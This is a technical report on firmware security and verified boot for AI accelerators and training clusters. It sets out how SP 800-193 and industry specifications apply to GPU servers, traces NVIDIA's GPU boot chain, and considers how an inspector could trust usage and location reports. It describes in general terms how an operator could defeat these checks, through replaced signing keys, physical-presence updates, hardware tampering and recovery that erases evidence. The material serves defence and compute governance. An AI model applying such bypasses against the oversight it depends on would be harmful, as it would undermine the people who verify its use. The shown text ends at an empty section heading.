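# Firmware integrity and verified boot for AI accelerators and training clusters

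## Firmware in a training cluster and the ways to check it

Firmware is the low-level code that runs beneath the operating system to start and control a hardware device. *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks* (2018), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that firmware is stored in the device's nonvolatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. A training cluster is the installation on which a company trains large AI models. It contains thousands of accelerators, which are chips built or used for AI computation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. It also contains ordinary processors, switches, network cards and power equipment. Nearly all of these parts run their own firmware.

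Anyone who controls a device's firmware controls the device, often in ways that the operating system cannot detect. Engineers have therefore spent years developing methods to check that a machine's firmware has been approved, mostly to keep intruders out of PCs and servers. Governments would now also like to use these methods so that they can rely on what AI chips report about their own use and location, even when the company that owns the chips might prefer to hide it.

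### From power-on to a running server

NVIDIA's DGX B200, a server with eight GPUs, is a fair example of the servers that make up a training cluster. When a technician plugs it in, the main processor is one of the later parts to start. The power supplies have small controllers with firmware, and the programmable logic that connects the board's components has firmware too. The baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer, also starts early. Administrators use it to manage the server even when the main processor is off.

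Frazelle's *Securing the Boot Process* describes the rest of the order, which is much the same on most servers. The BMC configures the hardware and then releases the main processor from reset, a state in which it executes nothing. The processor loads its boot firmware (the BIOS, or UEFI in its modern form) from a flash memory chip on the board. The boot firmware finds a bootloader on the disk, and the bootloader loads the operating system.

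Some companies add a chip that runs before the rest of this boot sequence. Google's Titan sits between the main processor and the flash chip that holds the boot firmware. It keeps the whole machine in reset while it tests its own memory, checks its own firmware and then checks the boot firmware, before letting the normal sequence begin. The DGX B200 has similar chips protecting its BMC and its boot firmware. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a similar arrangement inside recent NVIDIA GPUs, where a security processor starts first and authenticates the next piece of firmware before running it.

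Different layers of firmware need different resets before an update takes effect. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* requires only a BMC reset to activate new BMC firmware, but a power cycle of the system to activate new firmware in the BIOS, the GPU tray and the internal data switches. To activate new firmware in the guarding chips and the programmable logic, the administrator has to unplug every power supply. A server can therefore reboot many times after an update while its lowest layers still run the old firmware.

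The table below draws on the component list in NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*.

| Part | What it does | Firmware in one DGX B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor | Runs the operating system | BIOS |
| Management controllers | Control and monitor the server from outside the operating system | BMC, plus a second controller on the GPU tray |
| Accelerators | Do the AI computation | GPU boot firmware (VBIOS) |
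| Switches | Carry data between GPUs and between parts of the server | NVSwitch, two PCIe switches, and the retimers that refresh their signals |
| Network cards | Link the server to others | Intel Ethernet adapters |
| Programmable logic | Connects and coordinates the other components | Logic chips on the motherboard and midplane, and another on the GPU tray |
| Power supplies | Convert and regulate power | Six units |
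| Storage and security chips | Hold data, keys and records of start-up | Solid-state drives, a Trusted Platform Module, and the guarding chips |

The list names parts from eight companies besides NVIDIA. One make of power supply has three firmware version numbers. Updating the motherboard side from the previous release takes about 85 minutes if the administrator updates one component at a time.

A full rack has more firmware. NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* has separate files for two kinds of network card, the power shelf's supplies and its controller. Each of the rack's switches is also a computer that needs a BMC, a BIOS, programmable logic and an operating system. The full count may be higher still. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft of NIST's guidance, put the number of programmable microcontrollers in a system at tens or hundreds and included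 some fans. Minor components matter too, because an attacker who corrupts a network card's firmware can use the card to copy data out or to interfere with traffic passing through it.

### Hashes, signatures and roots of trust

Nearly every method of checking firmware starts with a hash, a fixed-length number that a hash function computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and if the function is secure, nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.

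Suppose a firmware image consisted of the five letters "hello". The widely used function SHA-256 gives it a hash that begins 2cf24dba. Changing the first letter to a capital alters only one bit, but the new hash begins 185f8db3 and has no visible relation to the first.

A device can check firmware against a hash only if it already knows the correct value. A digital signature removes this requirement. The firmware's maker keeps a private key and distributes a matching public key. Before release, the maker hashes the image and uses the private key to compute a signature that is valid only for that hash. Any device with the public key can then hash the image it receives and check whether the signature matches. If the maker signed "hello", whose hash begins 2cf24dba, and an attacker changed it to "Hello", the device would compute a hash beginning 185f8db3 and the check would fail. The attacker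 cannot compute a valid signature for the altered image without the private key.

An attacker might instead replace the public key along with the image. The device therefore needs a fixed point against which to check the key itself. The Open Compute Project's *Hardware Secure Boot*, a specification by engineers from Microsoft, Google, Intel and other firms, describes a standard arrangement:

1. Before the device goes into service, someone burns a hash of the signer's public key into fuses, a form of memory that a device can write only once.
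2. At every start, code in the chip's read-only memory (ROM) copies the public key and the first piece of changeable firmware into memory inside the chip.
3. The ROM code hashes that key and compares the result with the fuses.
4. If they match, it uses the key to check the firmware's signature, and runs the firmware only if the signature fits.

Without the copying in the second step, the ROM code would check the firmware in the external flash chip, and an attacker who controlled that chip could supply the genuine file for the check and a different one for execution.

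The ROM code and the fuses in this arrangement form a root of trust, a component that everyone has to assume works correctly because nothing beneath it can check it. An internal root of trust sits inside the chip it protects, while an external one, such as Titan, is a separate chip on the same board. In a chain of trust, each component checks the one above it, starting with the root. Engineers build from the bottom because a flaw in any layer can undermine the protections that rest on it, as NIST's *Roots of Trust* points out.

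The assumption at the root of verified boot can be wrong. Intel's Boot Guard verifies a processor's boot firmware against a key in one-time fuses. In 2018 the researcher Trammell Hudson described a flaw in Boot Guard that, according to Frazelle, let an attacker boot a machine normally with unsigned firmware.

### Blocking, recording and reporting

In verified boot, each start-up stage checks the signature of the next before running it. Vendors usually call this secure boot. The Open Compute Project avoids the term "verified boot" because people understand different things by it. A device that finds a bad signature does not run the firmware and ideally falls back on a recovery procedure.

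In measured boot, each stage hashes the next stage's code, records the hash (called a measurement), and then runs the code whatever the hash is. Servers commonly store these measurements in a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that also stores keys.

In attestation, the device signs a statement of its identity and measurements and sends it to a verifier, which may be a person or a program. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are the measurements that genuine, approved firmware should produce.

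| What happens | Verified boot | Measured boot | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the firmware without the signing key | Blocks it | Runs it and records an unexpected hash | Shows the verifier a mismatch |
| Someone installs an old, genuine version with a known flaw | Runs it, unless the device also checks version numbers | Records the old version's hash | Lets the verifier spot the old version |
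| The maker signs firmware containing a hidden back door | Runs it | Records the hash everyone expects | Shows the verifier a match |
| An intruder exploits a flaw after start-up | Has already finished | Normally records nothing new | Normally still reports the state at start-up |

Of the three methods, only verified boot prevents anything by itself. Measurements and attestations do so only when someone acts on them, for instance by keeping a machine off the network until its measurements match the expected values. A Trusted Platform Module can automate part of this by "sealing" a secret, such as a decryption key, so that the chip releases it only when the measurements are correct. The methods work well together, and *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* notes that many designs combine them.

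A matching hash shows which code a device started, but not whether that code contains a back door. Frazelle concludes that firmware needs to be open source, because buyers who cannot read the code cannot rule out a back door. Most accelerator buyers have at least some firmware they cannot read.

### Three adversaries

The protection these measures give depends mostly on what the attacker can access and whose keys the device accepts.

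The first adversary is a remote intruder, or a malicious tenant renting time on the cluster, who can reach the machines only through software. This adversary targets firmware because malicious code in the boot firmware's flash chip survives wiping the operating system and even replacing the disk. The BMC is an especially valuable target. NVIDIA's security team warns that an attacker who compromises it gains lasting access to every system it controls, and that this access may be impossible to detect. Verified boot works well against this adversary, who may overwrite the flash chip but has no signing key, so the device rejects the altered firmware at the next start.

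The second is a supplier or an insider, someone with legitimate access at some point in the device's life. A dishonest employee of the firmware's maker could get malicious code signed, and verified boot would then allow it to run. Some devices accept a firmware update from anyone who proves physical presence, for example by pressing a button, and Regenscheid warns that this exposes them to rogue administrators. The usual defences against insiders are mostly outside the chip: locked rooms, split responsibilities, and public logs of every firmware version that an organisation has signed.

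The third is the operator, meaning whoever owns or runs the cluster and has physical access to it. For most of its history, firmware security was meant to protect the operator. Treating the operator as an adversary makes sense only if someone else depends on what its machines report, as governments increasingly do. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above its own threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that companies report about themselves and had no independent technical way to check them.

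Export controls raise the same difficulty about location, because a smuggler who runs a cluster has a strong reason to falsify where its chips are. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives passed the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to come with a way to verify whether anyone has diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text, which allows mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware as well as physical ones such as audits. The same month US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* (Asianet Newsable). By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed (Eastland, *US Congress moves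 closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

If an inspector relies on a GPU's firmware to count the GPU's computations, an intruder has to alter the firmware to falsify the count, and verified boot blocks the alteration. The operator, however, may be able to install its own signing key, because the Open Compute Project specification requires that a device permit a complete transfer of control to its customer, including the replacement of the maker's keys. That rule protects a cloud company from its suppliers, but it also means that verified boot on such a device accepts whatever firmware the operator has chosen to sign. IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* uses the term "firmware owner" for the party whose verification key is in the device, who need not have bought the device or even possess it.

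An inspector would therefore prefer the key to stay with the manufacturer. With Boot Guard, for example, only Intel or the machine's maker can sign the firmware, which Frazelle criticises as an infringement of the owner's rights. Even then, an operator with tools and time can attack the hardware by swapping a flash chip, disturbing the voltage during the signature check, or trying to extract a secret key from a chip's power consumption. Ansari cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that the existing security features of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, designed for clouds with many tenants, "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

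That finding is less damning than it sounds, because operators differ in what they will attempt. A commercial firm that wants to dodge a reporting rule will mostly look for weaknesses in software and firmware, which Ansari thinks signed firmware and properly enforced verified boot can in principle address. A state can afford a laboratory that opens chips and edits their circuits, but the expense makes it implausible to do this to thousands of chips one by one. Ansari therefore proposes a more modest standard than tamper-proof hardware: cheating should cost a company more than complying, and an attack by a state should leave traces that an inspector can find. Finding those traces requires inspectors to have access to the chips.

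## Do the server firmware standards cover accelerators?

The main public guidance on firmware security is NIST's Special Publication (SP) 800-193, published in May 2018. It lists GPUs among the devices it covers, and most of its requirements fit an AI server with little adjustment. But NIST wrote it to protect a machine's owner from attackers, and several of its rules make exceptions for anyone the owner authorises, so it is much less useful to an inspector who does not trust the owner.

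### From the BIOS to every device

NIST began with the PC BIOS. SP 800-147, published in April 2011, recommends that the BIOS accept only signed updates and that the flash memory holding it block all other changes. SP 800-147B, published in August 2014, covers servers, where a BMC can often update the BIOS over the network.

In December 2011 NIST also drafted SP 800-155, on measuring the BIOS and reporting the measurements so that an administrator would notice a change. NIST never finished it. The *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026), a set of requirements from the National Information Assurance Partnership, the US programme that oversees security evaluations of commercial products, still lists it as a draft. The lack of a final standard matters for compute governance because an inspector depends on a machine's ability to report what it is running.

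SP 800-193 extended NIST's firmware guidance from the BIOS to the rest of the machine. Regenscheid's May 2017 draft lists management controllers, disk drives, network controllers and GPUs among the parts whose firmware is critical to security but which the earlier guidance had not addressed. It also adds rules for detecting and repairing corrupted firmware, whereas the BIOS guidelines covered only preventing corruption.

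NIST does not seem to have revised SP 800-193 since 2018. Its *News & Updates* page lists no revision or supplement between late July and early November 2026, and the requirements in the partnership's 2026 profile still come from the 2018 edition. The current guidance is therefore older than nearly all accelerators in today's clusters.

NIST has begun to look at AI data centres separately. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft that NIST opened for comment in July, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) count firmware attacks, including those on GPUs and network cards, among the most significant threats to these sites. They recommend hardware roots of trust but set no requirements for particular devices, and they do not cite SP 800-193. They conclude that AI data centres lack established security standards. In *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards*, Rekhi, Goren and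 Guo (2026) report a call from industry, academia and government for common vocabularies and trust models based on evidence. This work may lead to new guidance, but for now a manufacturer that wants detailed rules from NIST has to use SP 800-193.

### What counts as part of the platform

SP 800-193 applies to a "platform", meaning the hardware and firmware that a machine needs before it can load an operating system. It sets requirements for each device separately, because different companies often make the devices. The draft lists fourteen kinds of device, including BMCs, network cards, GPUs, storage drives, power supplies and programmable logic.

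Regenscheid describes a GPU as the main output device of a client machine, the part that drives the screen. That description is dated and doesn't fit an AI accelerator. He includes GPUs because an attacker who controls one could use it to attack the rest of the system, and that reason still holds. He adds that a GPU may carry two kinds of firmware. One runs on a small controller in the GPU. The other, called expansion ROM firmware, runs on the server's main processor during start-up, so a corrupted GPU card could run its code outside the GPU.

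TPUs, NVSwitches and retimers are not on the list, but Regenscheid warns that it is not exhaustive and expects platform makers to work out which other devices belong on it. A TPU does the same job as a GPU in an AI server and carries similar risks, so leaving it out would be hard to justify.

The draft's scope is less clear for a whole rack. It excludes peripherals, which it defines as devices physically outside the platform. A network switch is not a peripheral, because the draft treats it as a platform of its own. But a power shelf that feeds many servers is outside all of them, and a manufacturer could reasonably call it either a peripheral or a separate platform, which the draft would cover.

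### What the guidance asks of a device

The requirements fall under protection, detection and recovery. Protection blocks unauthorised changes, mainly by accepting only signed updates. Detection finds changes that got past protection, and recovery restores an authentic version. Each function needs a root of trust, but one chip can serve for all three.

A platform can earn one of three grades, depending on what its critical devices can do:

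- Protected: the devices meet the protection rules but may be unable to repair themselves. One that finds its firmware corrupted may only be able to alert an administrator or refuse to start.
- Recoverable: the devices can detect and repair corruption, but need not meet the protection rules.
- Resilient: the devices meet all the rules.

A server could be Recoverable even if an attacker can overwrite its GPU's firmware, as long as the server detects the change before running the altered version and restores a good one.

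A grade means little until the manufacturer states which devices it counted as critical. Regenscheid defines them as those "necessary to minimally restore operation of the system, and sufficient to restore complete functionality". An AI server can start and load Linux with none of its eight GPUs working, so a manufacturer thinking only of minimal operation could leave them out. Complete functionality requires them. I think that is the better standard for a machine built to run GPUs, but a buyer should ask which one the manufacturer used.

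The guidance's protections also cover "critical data", meaning stored settings and policies that must be valid for a device to stay secure. Examples include the order in which a server tries its boot devices and the settings that control which outside code the BIOS will start. The protections do not cover noncritical data, such as the asset tag that a company displays at start-up.

Some parts are too simple to check their own firmware. Regenscheid calls such a part a symbiont and the device that helps it a host device. The host device has to meet the requirements itself, because a compromised host can't be trusted to protect the symbiont. In an eight-GPU server, a BMC or a guarding chip might act as host device for the power supplies and retimers, while a GPU with its own security processor can do much of the checking itself.

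### An eight-GPU server, clause by clause

The table applies the main requirements to a server like the DGX B200, using the clause numbers from the 2017 draft. The final edition apparently kept the numbering but changed some of the wording. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, a specification for an open root of trust that chipmakers can build into their own chips, quotes many of the requirements under the same numbers with slightly different wording.

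| Clause | Requirement | In an eight-GPU server | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (1, 3, 5) | Security functions start from a root of trust that the operating system cannot interfere with | A GPU with a security processor can comply alone, while simpler parts need a host device | Carries over |
| 4.1.1 (6) | Firmware treats whatever the main processor's software sends it as untrusted | GPU firmware has to check what the GPU's own driver sends | Carries over |
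| 4.1.1 (7) | The chain of trust may take in code from outside nonvolatile storage, if an earlier link verifies it first | Firmware that the driver supplies at each start | Needs interpretation |
| 4.1.1 (8) | Host devices and symbionts communicate over a secure channel | Power supplies and retimers often use simple management buses with no encryption | Needs interpretation |
| 4.1.2 and 4.2.1.1 | Devices accept only updates with a valid signature | Every part with changeable firmware | Carries over, with an exception for physical presence |
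| 4.2.1.2 | Flash memory blocks all other changes to firmware | Each part's own flash, but not firmware files on the server's disk | Carries over in part |
| 4.2.1.3 | Devices can refuse an unauthorised rollback to a flawed version | Each part separately | Carries over |
| 4.2.3 | Software cannot interfere with critical firmware while it runs | Code that protects firmware, but perhaps not code that counts a GPU's work | Needs interpretation |
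| 4.2.4 | Changes to critical data pass a validity check and have an administrator's approval | Settings, but probably not usage readings | Missing for readings |
| 4.3.1 | The device or its host device checks firmware before it runs | GPUs, switches and network cards, with a weaker option for programmable logic | Carries over |
| 4.4.1 | A successful attack cannot leave firmware beyond repair | Each part, or its host device, needs a way to obtain an authentic copy | Carries over |
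| 4.4.2 | Devices can restore critical data from a backup or to factory defaults | Suits settings, but would erase a usage count | Missing for readings |
| None | No requirement | Which firmware a whole cluster should be running, and whether it is | Missing |

The rules on signed updates are the easiest to apply to accelerators, because they do not depend on what a device does. They require a signature with at least 112 bits of security, which means a forger would need roughly 2¹¹² operations. They also suit AI servers in which one component passes updates along to the GPUs. Each device verifies the updates it receives, alone or with its host device, so an attacker who controls only the component that passes them along cannot use it to install altered firmware on the GPUs.

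If a programmable logic chip cannot support a cryptographic check, clause 4.3.1 lets the manufacturer rely instead on hardware that detects a failed load. This hardware catches a damaged file, but not a malicious one that loads correctly. The weaker option could apply to several parts of a DGX B200.

NIST also seems to have downgraded a recovery requirement to a recommendation. In the draft, whatever detects corrupted firmware "shall" be capable of starting a repair, but CHIPS Alliance quotes the same clause with "should".

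### Firmware that arrives with the driver

Some GPUs get part of their firmware from the server instead of keeping it all in their own flash memory. NVIDIA's driver, which runs on the server's main processor, sends recent GPUs a large piece of their firmware each time it initialises them. This firmware is stored as a file on the server's disk with the rest of the driver.

SP 800-193 has no category for this kind of firmware. Clause 4.1.1 (7) comes closest, because it lets a chain of trust include code from outside nonvolatile storage if an earlier link verifies it. A disk is nonvolatile storage, so the clause fits only if the source is taken to be the main processor, which sends the file to the GPU. The draft allows the chain to be extended this way only "temporarily", a word that poorly describes firmware that stays in use for as long as the GPU runs. CHIPS Alliance's quotation of the clause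 omits that word, so NIST may have removed it in 2018.

Even then, the clause covers only code that belongs to a chain of trust, and firmware that only manages the GPU's work might not belong to one. Other clauses are also a poor fit for GPU firmware. The rule about flash memory does not cover firmware stored as a file on disk, which an administrator can replace. The GPU can still reject a replacement with a bad signature. But the rollback rule applies to updates, and an administrator might supply an older, genuine version at every start without doing anything the guidance would call an update.

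The sensible interpretation is to treat every load as an update, with the same signature and version checks. The guidance allows this, and a careful manufacturer would do it, but a manufacturer could skip the version check and still claim to conform.

### Readings and the code behind them

Compute governance would rely on telemetry, such as how much computation a GPU has done or how much power it has drawn. According to the draft, critical data commonly survives a loss of power, affects how the device behaves, and must be valid for the device to start and run properly. A usage count in ordinary memory is lost when the power goes off, and even one in permanent storage normally has no effect on how the GPU works. Usage readings are therefore probably not critical data, and SP 800-193 leaves non-critical data unprotected.

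Reclassifying usage counts as critical data would not help much. Clause 4.2.4 requires a device to check that new critical data is well formed, for example that a number is within an allowed range, and requires a platform administrator to authorise the change. The administrator works for the operator, so if the operator wanted to replace a true count with a lower one, the administrator would approve it and the lower number would pass the device's check. Clause 4.4.2 would also require the device to be able to restore factory defaults, which for a usage count presumably means zero.

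These rules make sense for settings, which an owner may have good reasons to change or reset. A usage counter needs nearly the opposite treatment, because nobody, including the owner, should be able to lower it. Reinterpreting the existing requirements wouldn't provide that protection, so the standards would need new ones.

The code that produces the readings gets only slightly more protection. Clause 4.2.3 protects "critical platform firmware" from interference by other software while it runs. The term covers firmware that protects, checks, repairs or updates other firmware, and firmware that protects critical data. Regenscheid notes that it excludes most of a PC's BIOS. It would probably also exclude GPU code that schedules and counts work. A conforming GPU would check this code before running it, at least if the code comes from the GPU's own flash, but would not have to isolate it once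 it is running.

### Thousands of servers at once

The guidance deals with one machine at a time, while a large training run uses thousands. Every GPU in a cluster could comply fully while running a different genuine firmware version from its neighbour. The guidance doesn't require a list of the firmware versions a cluster should run, or a record of which GPU belongs in which server. It also gives an inspector no way to tell whether every machine has responded.

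Frequent repairs make such records harder to keep. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. Because technicians replace parts so often, an operator who secretly moved GPUs elsewhere could describe the change as a repair.

An honest operator can fill this gap with management software that collects measurements from every device and compares them with an approved list. SP 800-193 helps a little by recommending that devices log corruption and repairs, and the draft adds that the logs should include some assurance of their integrity. An inspector would need more, because the operator runs the software that collects the logs and can decide which machines to connect to it.

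Regenscheid warns that recovery may also destroy evidence an investigator needs by overwriting a corrupted firmware image, and suggests keeping a copy of the attacked image where practical. This advice is useful to an operator investigating an attack, but an inspector who suspects the operator of altering the firmware would want it to be a strict requirement. Otherwise, the operator could erase the evidence by triggering a recovery before each inspection.

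### The exception for people in the room

The draft allows devices to offer a "secure local update", which requires proof of physical presence instead of a signature, so that a device can be rescued when its normal update and recovery mechanisms have failed. To keep out remote attackers, Regenscheid does not accept a command sent through a remote console, or anything malware could imitate, as proof of presence.

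That strictness does not stop an operator who is the adversary. The exception covers updates to the device's firmware, changes to its stored signing keys and updates to its local recovery image. An operator who is physically at the server could install altered firmware, a key that approves it and a matching recovery image, and the device would still conform to the draft.

The exception reflects how SP 800-193 divides authority. Usually the device's manufacturer vouches that an update is genuine, and the owner decides whether to install it. An intruder has neither power, but an operator has the right to decide what to install, which may include an older version. Physical presence can also bypass the manufacturer's authentication.

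Since the local update is optional, a government could require chips that lack it, though some failed devices would then be harder to recover. That would remove the route the guidance provides, but the operator would still have physical access to the hardware. CHIPS Alliance states that an attacker with such access can trivially defeat update and recovery functions wherever a designer puts them. It adds that a reasonably skilled attacker can bypass the checks of a separate guarding chip by inserting a device between that chip and the flash memory. A root of trust inside the accelerator is harder to bypass, which is one reason Caliptra was designed to be internal.

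### Industry specifications and outside reviews

SP 800-193 gives manufacturers considerable freedom over how a device checks its firmware, and it does not require the device to prove the result to anyone. A device that detects a problem can handle it internally by repairing the firmware, logging the event or raising an alert. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, goes further on both points. Its secure boot specification sets out how to check the firmware, starting with the fuses.

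According to CHIPS Alliance, the project's attestation specification requires a device to have a cryptographic identity with which to sign its attestations. The specification continues the work on reporting measurements that NIST left unfinished in SP 800-155, and extends it from the BIOS to individual devices such as GPUs, network cards and drives. It is the most useful addition for an inspector, because a signed report from a device is stronger evidence than an operator's statement about it. The secure boot specification is less helpful because it entitles the operator to replace the signing keys.

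Private companies do not have to follow any of these standards. The "shall" clauses in NIST SP 800-193 bind only those who claim to conform to it. NIST does not certify products against it, so a statement that a server "complies with SP 800-193" is normally the manufacturer's own. The Open Compute Project's specifications work in much the same way, except that a large customer can write them into a purchase contract.

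The project also runs two schemes that help buyers compare products. Suppliers who want the project to recognise a product fill in a security profile, and may answer no to any question. Those who meet further requirements can apply for a bronze, silver or gold security badge, which the project reassesses each year. A badge is therefore based largely on what the supplier declares.

The other scheme, S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), began in 2023. A manufacturer hires a security firm from the project's approved list to examine a device's design and code. The firm issues a short public report with the hash of the firmware it reviewed and any serious flaws that remain. The hash makes the report more useful than an ordinary certificate, because a customer can compare it with the measurement in a device's attestation to check whether the device is running the reviewed version.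 But the reviewers look for vulnerabilities and do not test conformity with SP 800-193. Each firmware update also needs a new review, because it changes the hash.

The National Information Assurance Partnership's profile comes closest to an audit against NIST's rules. It turns requirements from SP 800-147, 147B and 193 into tests that accredited laboratories carry out in Common Criteria evaluations. It lists GPUs and network cards among a platform's typical components, so the evaluation of an eight-GPU server should include them. An accelerator card on its own probably would not qualify, because the profile is for complete machines such as servers and laptops. Network switches fall under a different profile.

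The partnership also states which attackers it expects. Its profile for a server in a secure data centre adds no physical protections, because the partnership assumes that the building provides them. A stricter option adds them for buyers who cannot rely on the building or who want more security. An inspector who distrusts the operator would have to insist on the stricter option, since the operator controls the building.

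No accelerator appears to have a published assessment against SP 800-193, either a clause-by-clause one from its manufacturer or one from an independent laboratory. The nearest equivalents are for Caliptra, a root of trust built into accelerators and other chips. CHIPS Alliance has published a table that matches Caliptra to the individual clauses, but it assigns most of the update and recovery requirements to other parts of the system. NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra's security for Microsoft, checking among other things whether an attacker could drop measurements undetected and whether Caliptra's defences against induced hardware faults were sound. An accelerator that includes Caliptra would have an externally reviewed root of trust, but its manufacturer would still have to show that the rest of the chip meets the remaining clauses.

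## How an accelerator checks its firmware at start-up

NIST lets manufacturers decide how a device checks its firmware, so two accelerators can follow the same guidance and still start up very differently. NVIDIA's recent GPUs are the best documented. They check their firmware in a chain that begins inside the chip, and outsiders can now trace most of it. AMD, Google, Amazon and Microsoft publish far less about how their accelerators start.

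### NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs

The H100 belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, and the B200 to Blackwell, which followed it. Most of what outsiders know about their start-up comes from two accounts, neither of them an NVIDIA specification. The Linux kernel documentation describes the sequence for people working on nova-core, an open-source driver for these GPUs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together from NVIDIA's patents, its driver code and what they observed when the driver started an H100. Together they give this order:

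1. On boards that have one, an external root of trust starts first. This is a Microchip controller, the CEC1736. It authenticates the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor inside the GPU.
2. The FSP starts from its own ROM, which authenticates the same firmware again.
3. Once the server's operating system is running, NVIDIA's driver puts two more pieces of firmware into the server's ordinary memory. It waits until a register shows that the FSP is ready, then sends the FSP a "chain of trust" message with the address of the first piece.
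4. The FSP copies this first piece, called the first mutable code, checks its signature and runs it.
5. The first mutable code copies the second piece, the resource manager, into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it on the GPU System Processor (GSP).

If the signature check in step 4 fails, the FSP does not run the code, and the driver never gets the firmware it needs to operate the GPU.

The GSP initialises the GPU and manages its resources, so firmware that counts or limits the GPU's work would probably run there. The check in step 5 therefore matters most for compute governance, though it is reliable only if the earlier checks are too.

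The first two steps both check the same firmware. An NVIDIA engineer explains why in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, and regards the external chip as the more fundamental root of trust because it starts first and controls all updates to the flash memory on the GPU's board. That makes sense against a remote intruder, but an operator could bypass the external chip by tampering with the board, so the FSP's own check inside the GPU matters more against an operator.

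### The public key in the driver's message

The driver's message contains the address of the first mutable code, a SHA-384 hash, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and a signature. It also gives the FSP the locations of a memory region to reserve and of the GSP's start-up settings. An RSA key of this length provides about 128 bits of security, which exceeds the 112-bit minimum in SP 800-193.

The key could be the weak point, because the driver supplies it along with the signature. An attacker who controlled the driver could substitute a different key unless the FSP compares the key with something the driver cannot change, such as a hash in the GPU's fuses or ROM.

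The kernel documentation describes no such comparison. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA signs both pieces of firmware, and the GPU accepts only components signed by a trusted authority. This implies the GPU can recognise NVIDIA's key, but Gu and colleagues do not explain how. NVIDIA very probably uses fuses or ROM, as in the Open Compute Project's standard arrangement. An inspector would want to know which, because a key in ROM is permanent, whereas a design based on fuses may let the manufacturer retire one key and add another. The inspector would also want to know whether the GPU accepts more than one key, such as a second one for NVIDIA's own testing.

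Some of the information that the driver sends is unsigned. Gu and colleagues found that the driver calculates how much memory the GSP's firmware needs, and that the first mutable code uses those figures when it sets memory aside. The firmware's signature does not cover these figures. The receiving code can address this kind of weakness by treating the figures as untrusted and checking that they are plausible, as SP 800-193 already requires.

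NVIDIA leaves other parts of the sequence unexplained:

- **Old versions.** The kernel documentation does not mention a version check, which the FSP would need in order to refuse an old image with a genuine signature.
- **SEC2.** This is another security processor in the GPU. The forum thread puts it last in the chain, after the GSP, and the kernel documentation leaves it out of the Hopper and Blackwell sequence altogether. Gu and colleagues, however, found signs in NVIDIA's driver that a Blackwell GPU can use SEC2 in place of the FSP to start the GSP. The accounts may describe different products or modes. NVIDIA has not published how the GSP hands over to SEC2, and researchers cannot watch it happen inside the chip.
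- **Names.** Gu and colleagues read the initials FMC as "first mutable code", while the kernel documentation expands them as "Falcon Microcontroller". That is a small thing, but it gives an idea of how little official documentation outsiders have to work with.

Checking the firmware also does not determine the GPU's settings. Through the FSP, software can read and change settings without a firmware update. These include memory error correction, the links between GPUs, and confidential computing, a mode meant to hide a customer's data from whoever runs the server. The GPU stores the lasting value of each setting separately from its firmware and applies it at the next start. Two GPUs could therefore run identical, correctly signed firmware and behave differently, so an inspector would have to know the settings as well.

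### The longer sequence on Ampere

Ampere, the generation before Hopper, also verified its firmware, but in more stages and with more work for the driver. The driver had to extract code from the GPU's boot firmware (the VBIOS), use it to prepare the GPU, and then manage SEC2 and the GSP directly. ROM in SEC2 checked a program called the Booter, which checked and loaded the GSP's resource manager.

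On Hopper and Blackwell, one exchange of messages with the FSP replaces all of this. NVIDIA has less code to get right, and a compromised driver has fewer opportunities to interfere. The newer design improves on an existing form of verified boot by simplifying it.

### Firmware that is not in the GPU when the power is off

Firmware security has traditionally concentrated on protecting "firmware at rest", which normally means the copy that stays in a device's own flash memory between starts. On Hopper and Blackwell, the GPU's flash holds only part of the firmware.

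| Firmware | Where it is between starts | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The FSP's boot ROM | Inside the GPU | It cannot change |
| The FSP's own firmware | Flash memory on the GPU's board | A flash update, under the control of the external root of trust on boards that have one |
| First mutable code and GSP resource manager | Files that come with the driver, normally on the server's disk | A driver update |

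This arrangement makes tampering easier to remove, because wiping the server's disk erases an altered driver file but not malicious code in a flash chip. The altered file also should not run, because the GPU checks the file at every start. An intruder who tampers with it can stop the GPU from working but should not be able to take control of it.

One traditional way to inspect a suspicious device is to read out its flash chip and compare the contents with a known good copy. On these GPUs, that would miss the resource manager, which is probably the part an inspector cares about most. The GPU loads the resource manager from a file on the server's disk, but reading that file would show only what the GPU would load next, since the operator could have replaced the file after the last load.

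A GPU's firmware can also differ from one user to the next. Gu and colleagues ran two virtual machines with different releases of NVIDIA's driver on a server with eight H100s. NVIDIA normally packages the GSP's firmware with the driver, so a GPU in that server would have received different firmware depending on which virtual machine was using it. In a cloud that works this way, the tenant chooses part of the GPU's firmware, but only from versions that NVIDIA has signed. A record of which firmware a GPU runs therefore has to come from a measurement at each start, because the firmware can't be identified from the GPU's serial number or flash chip.

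### What AMD, Google, Amazon and Microsoft disclose

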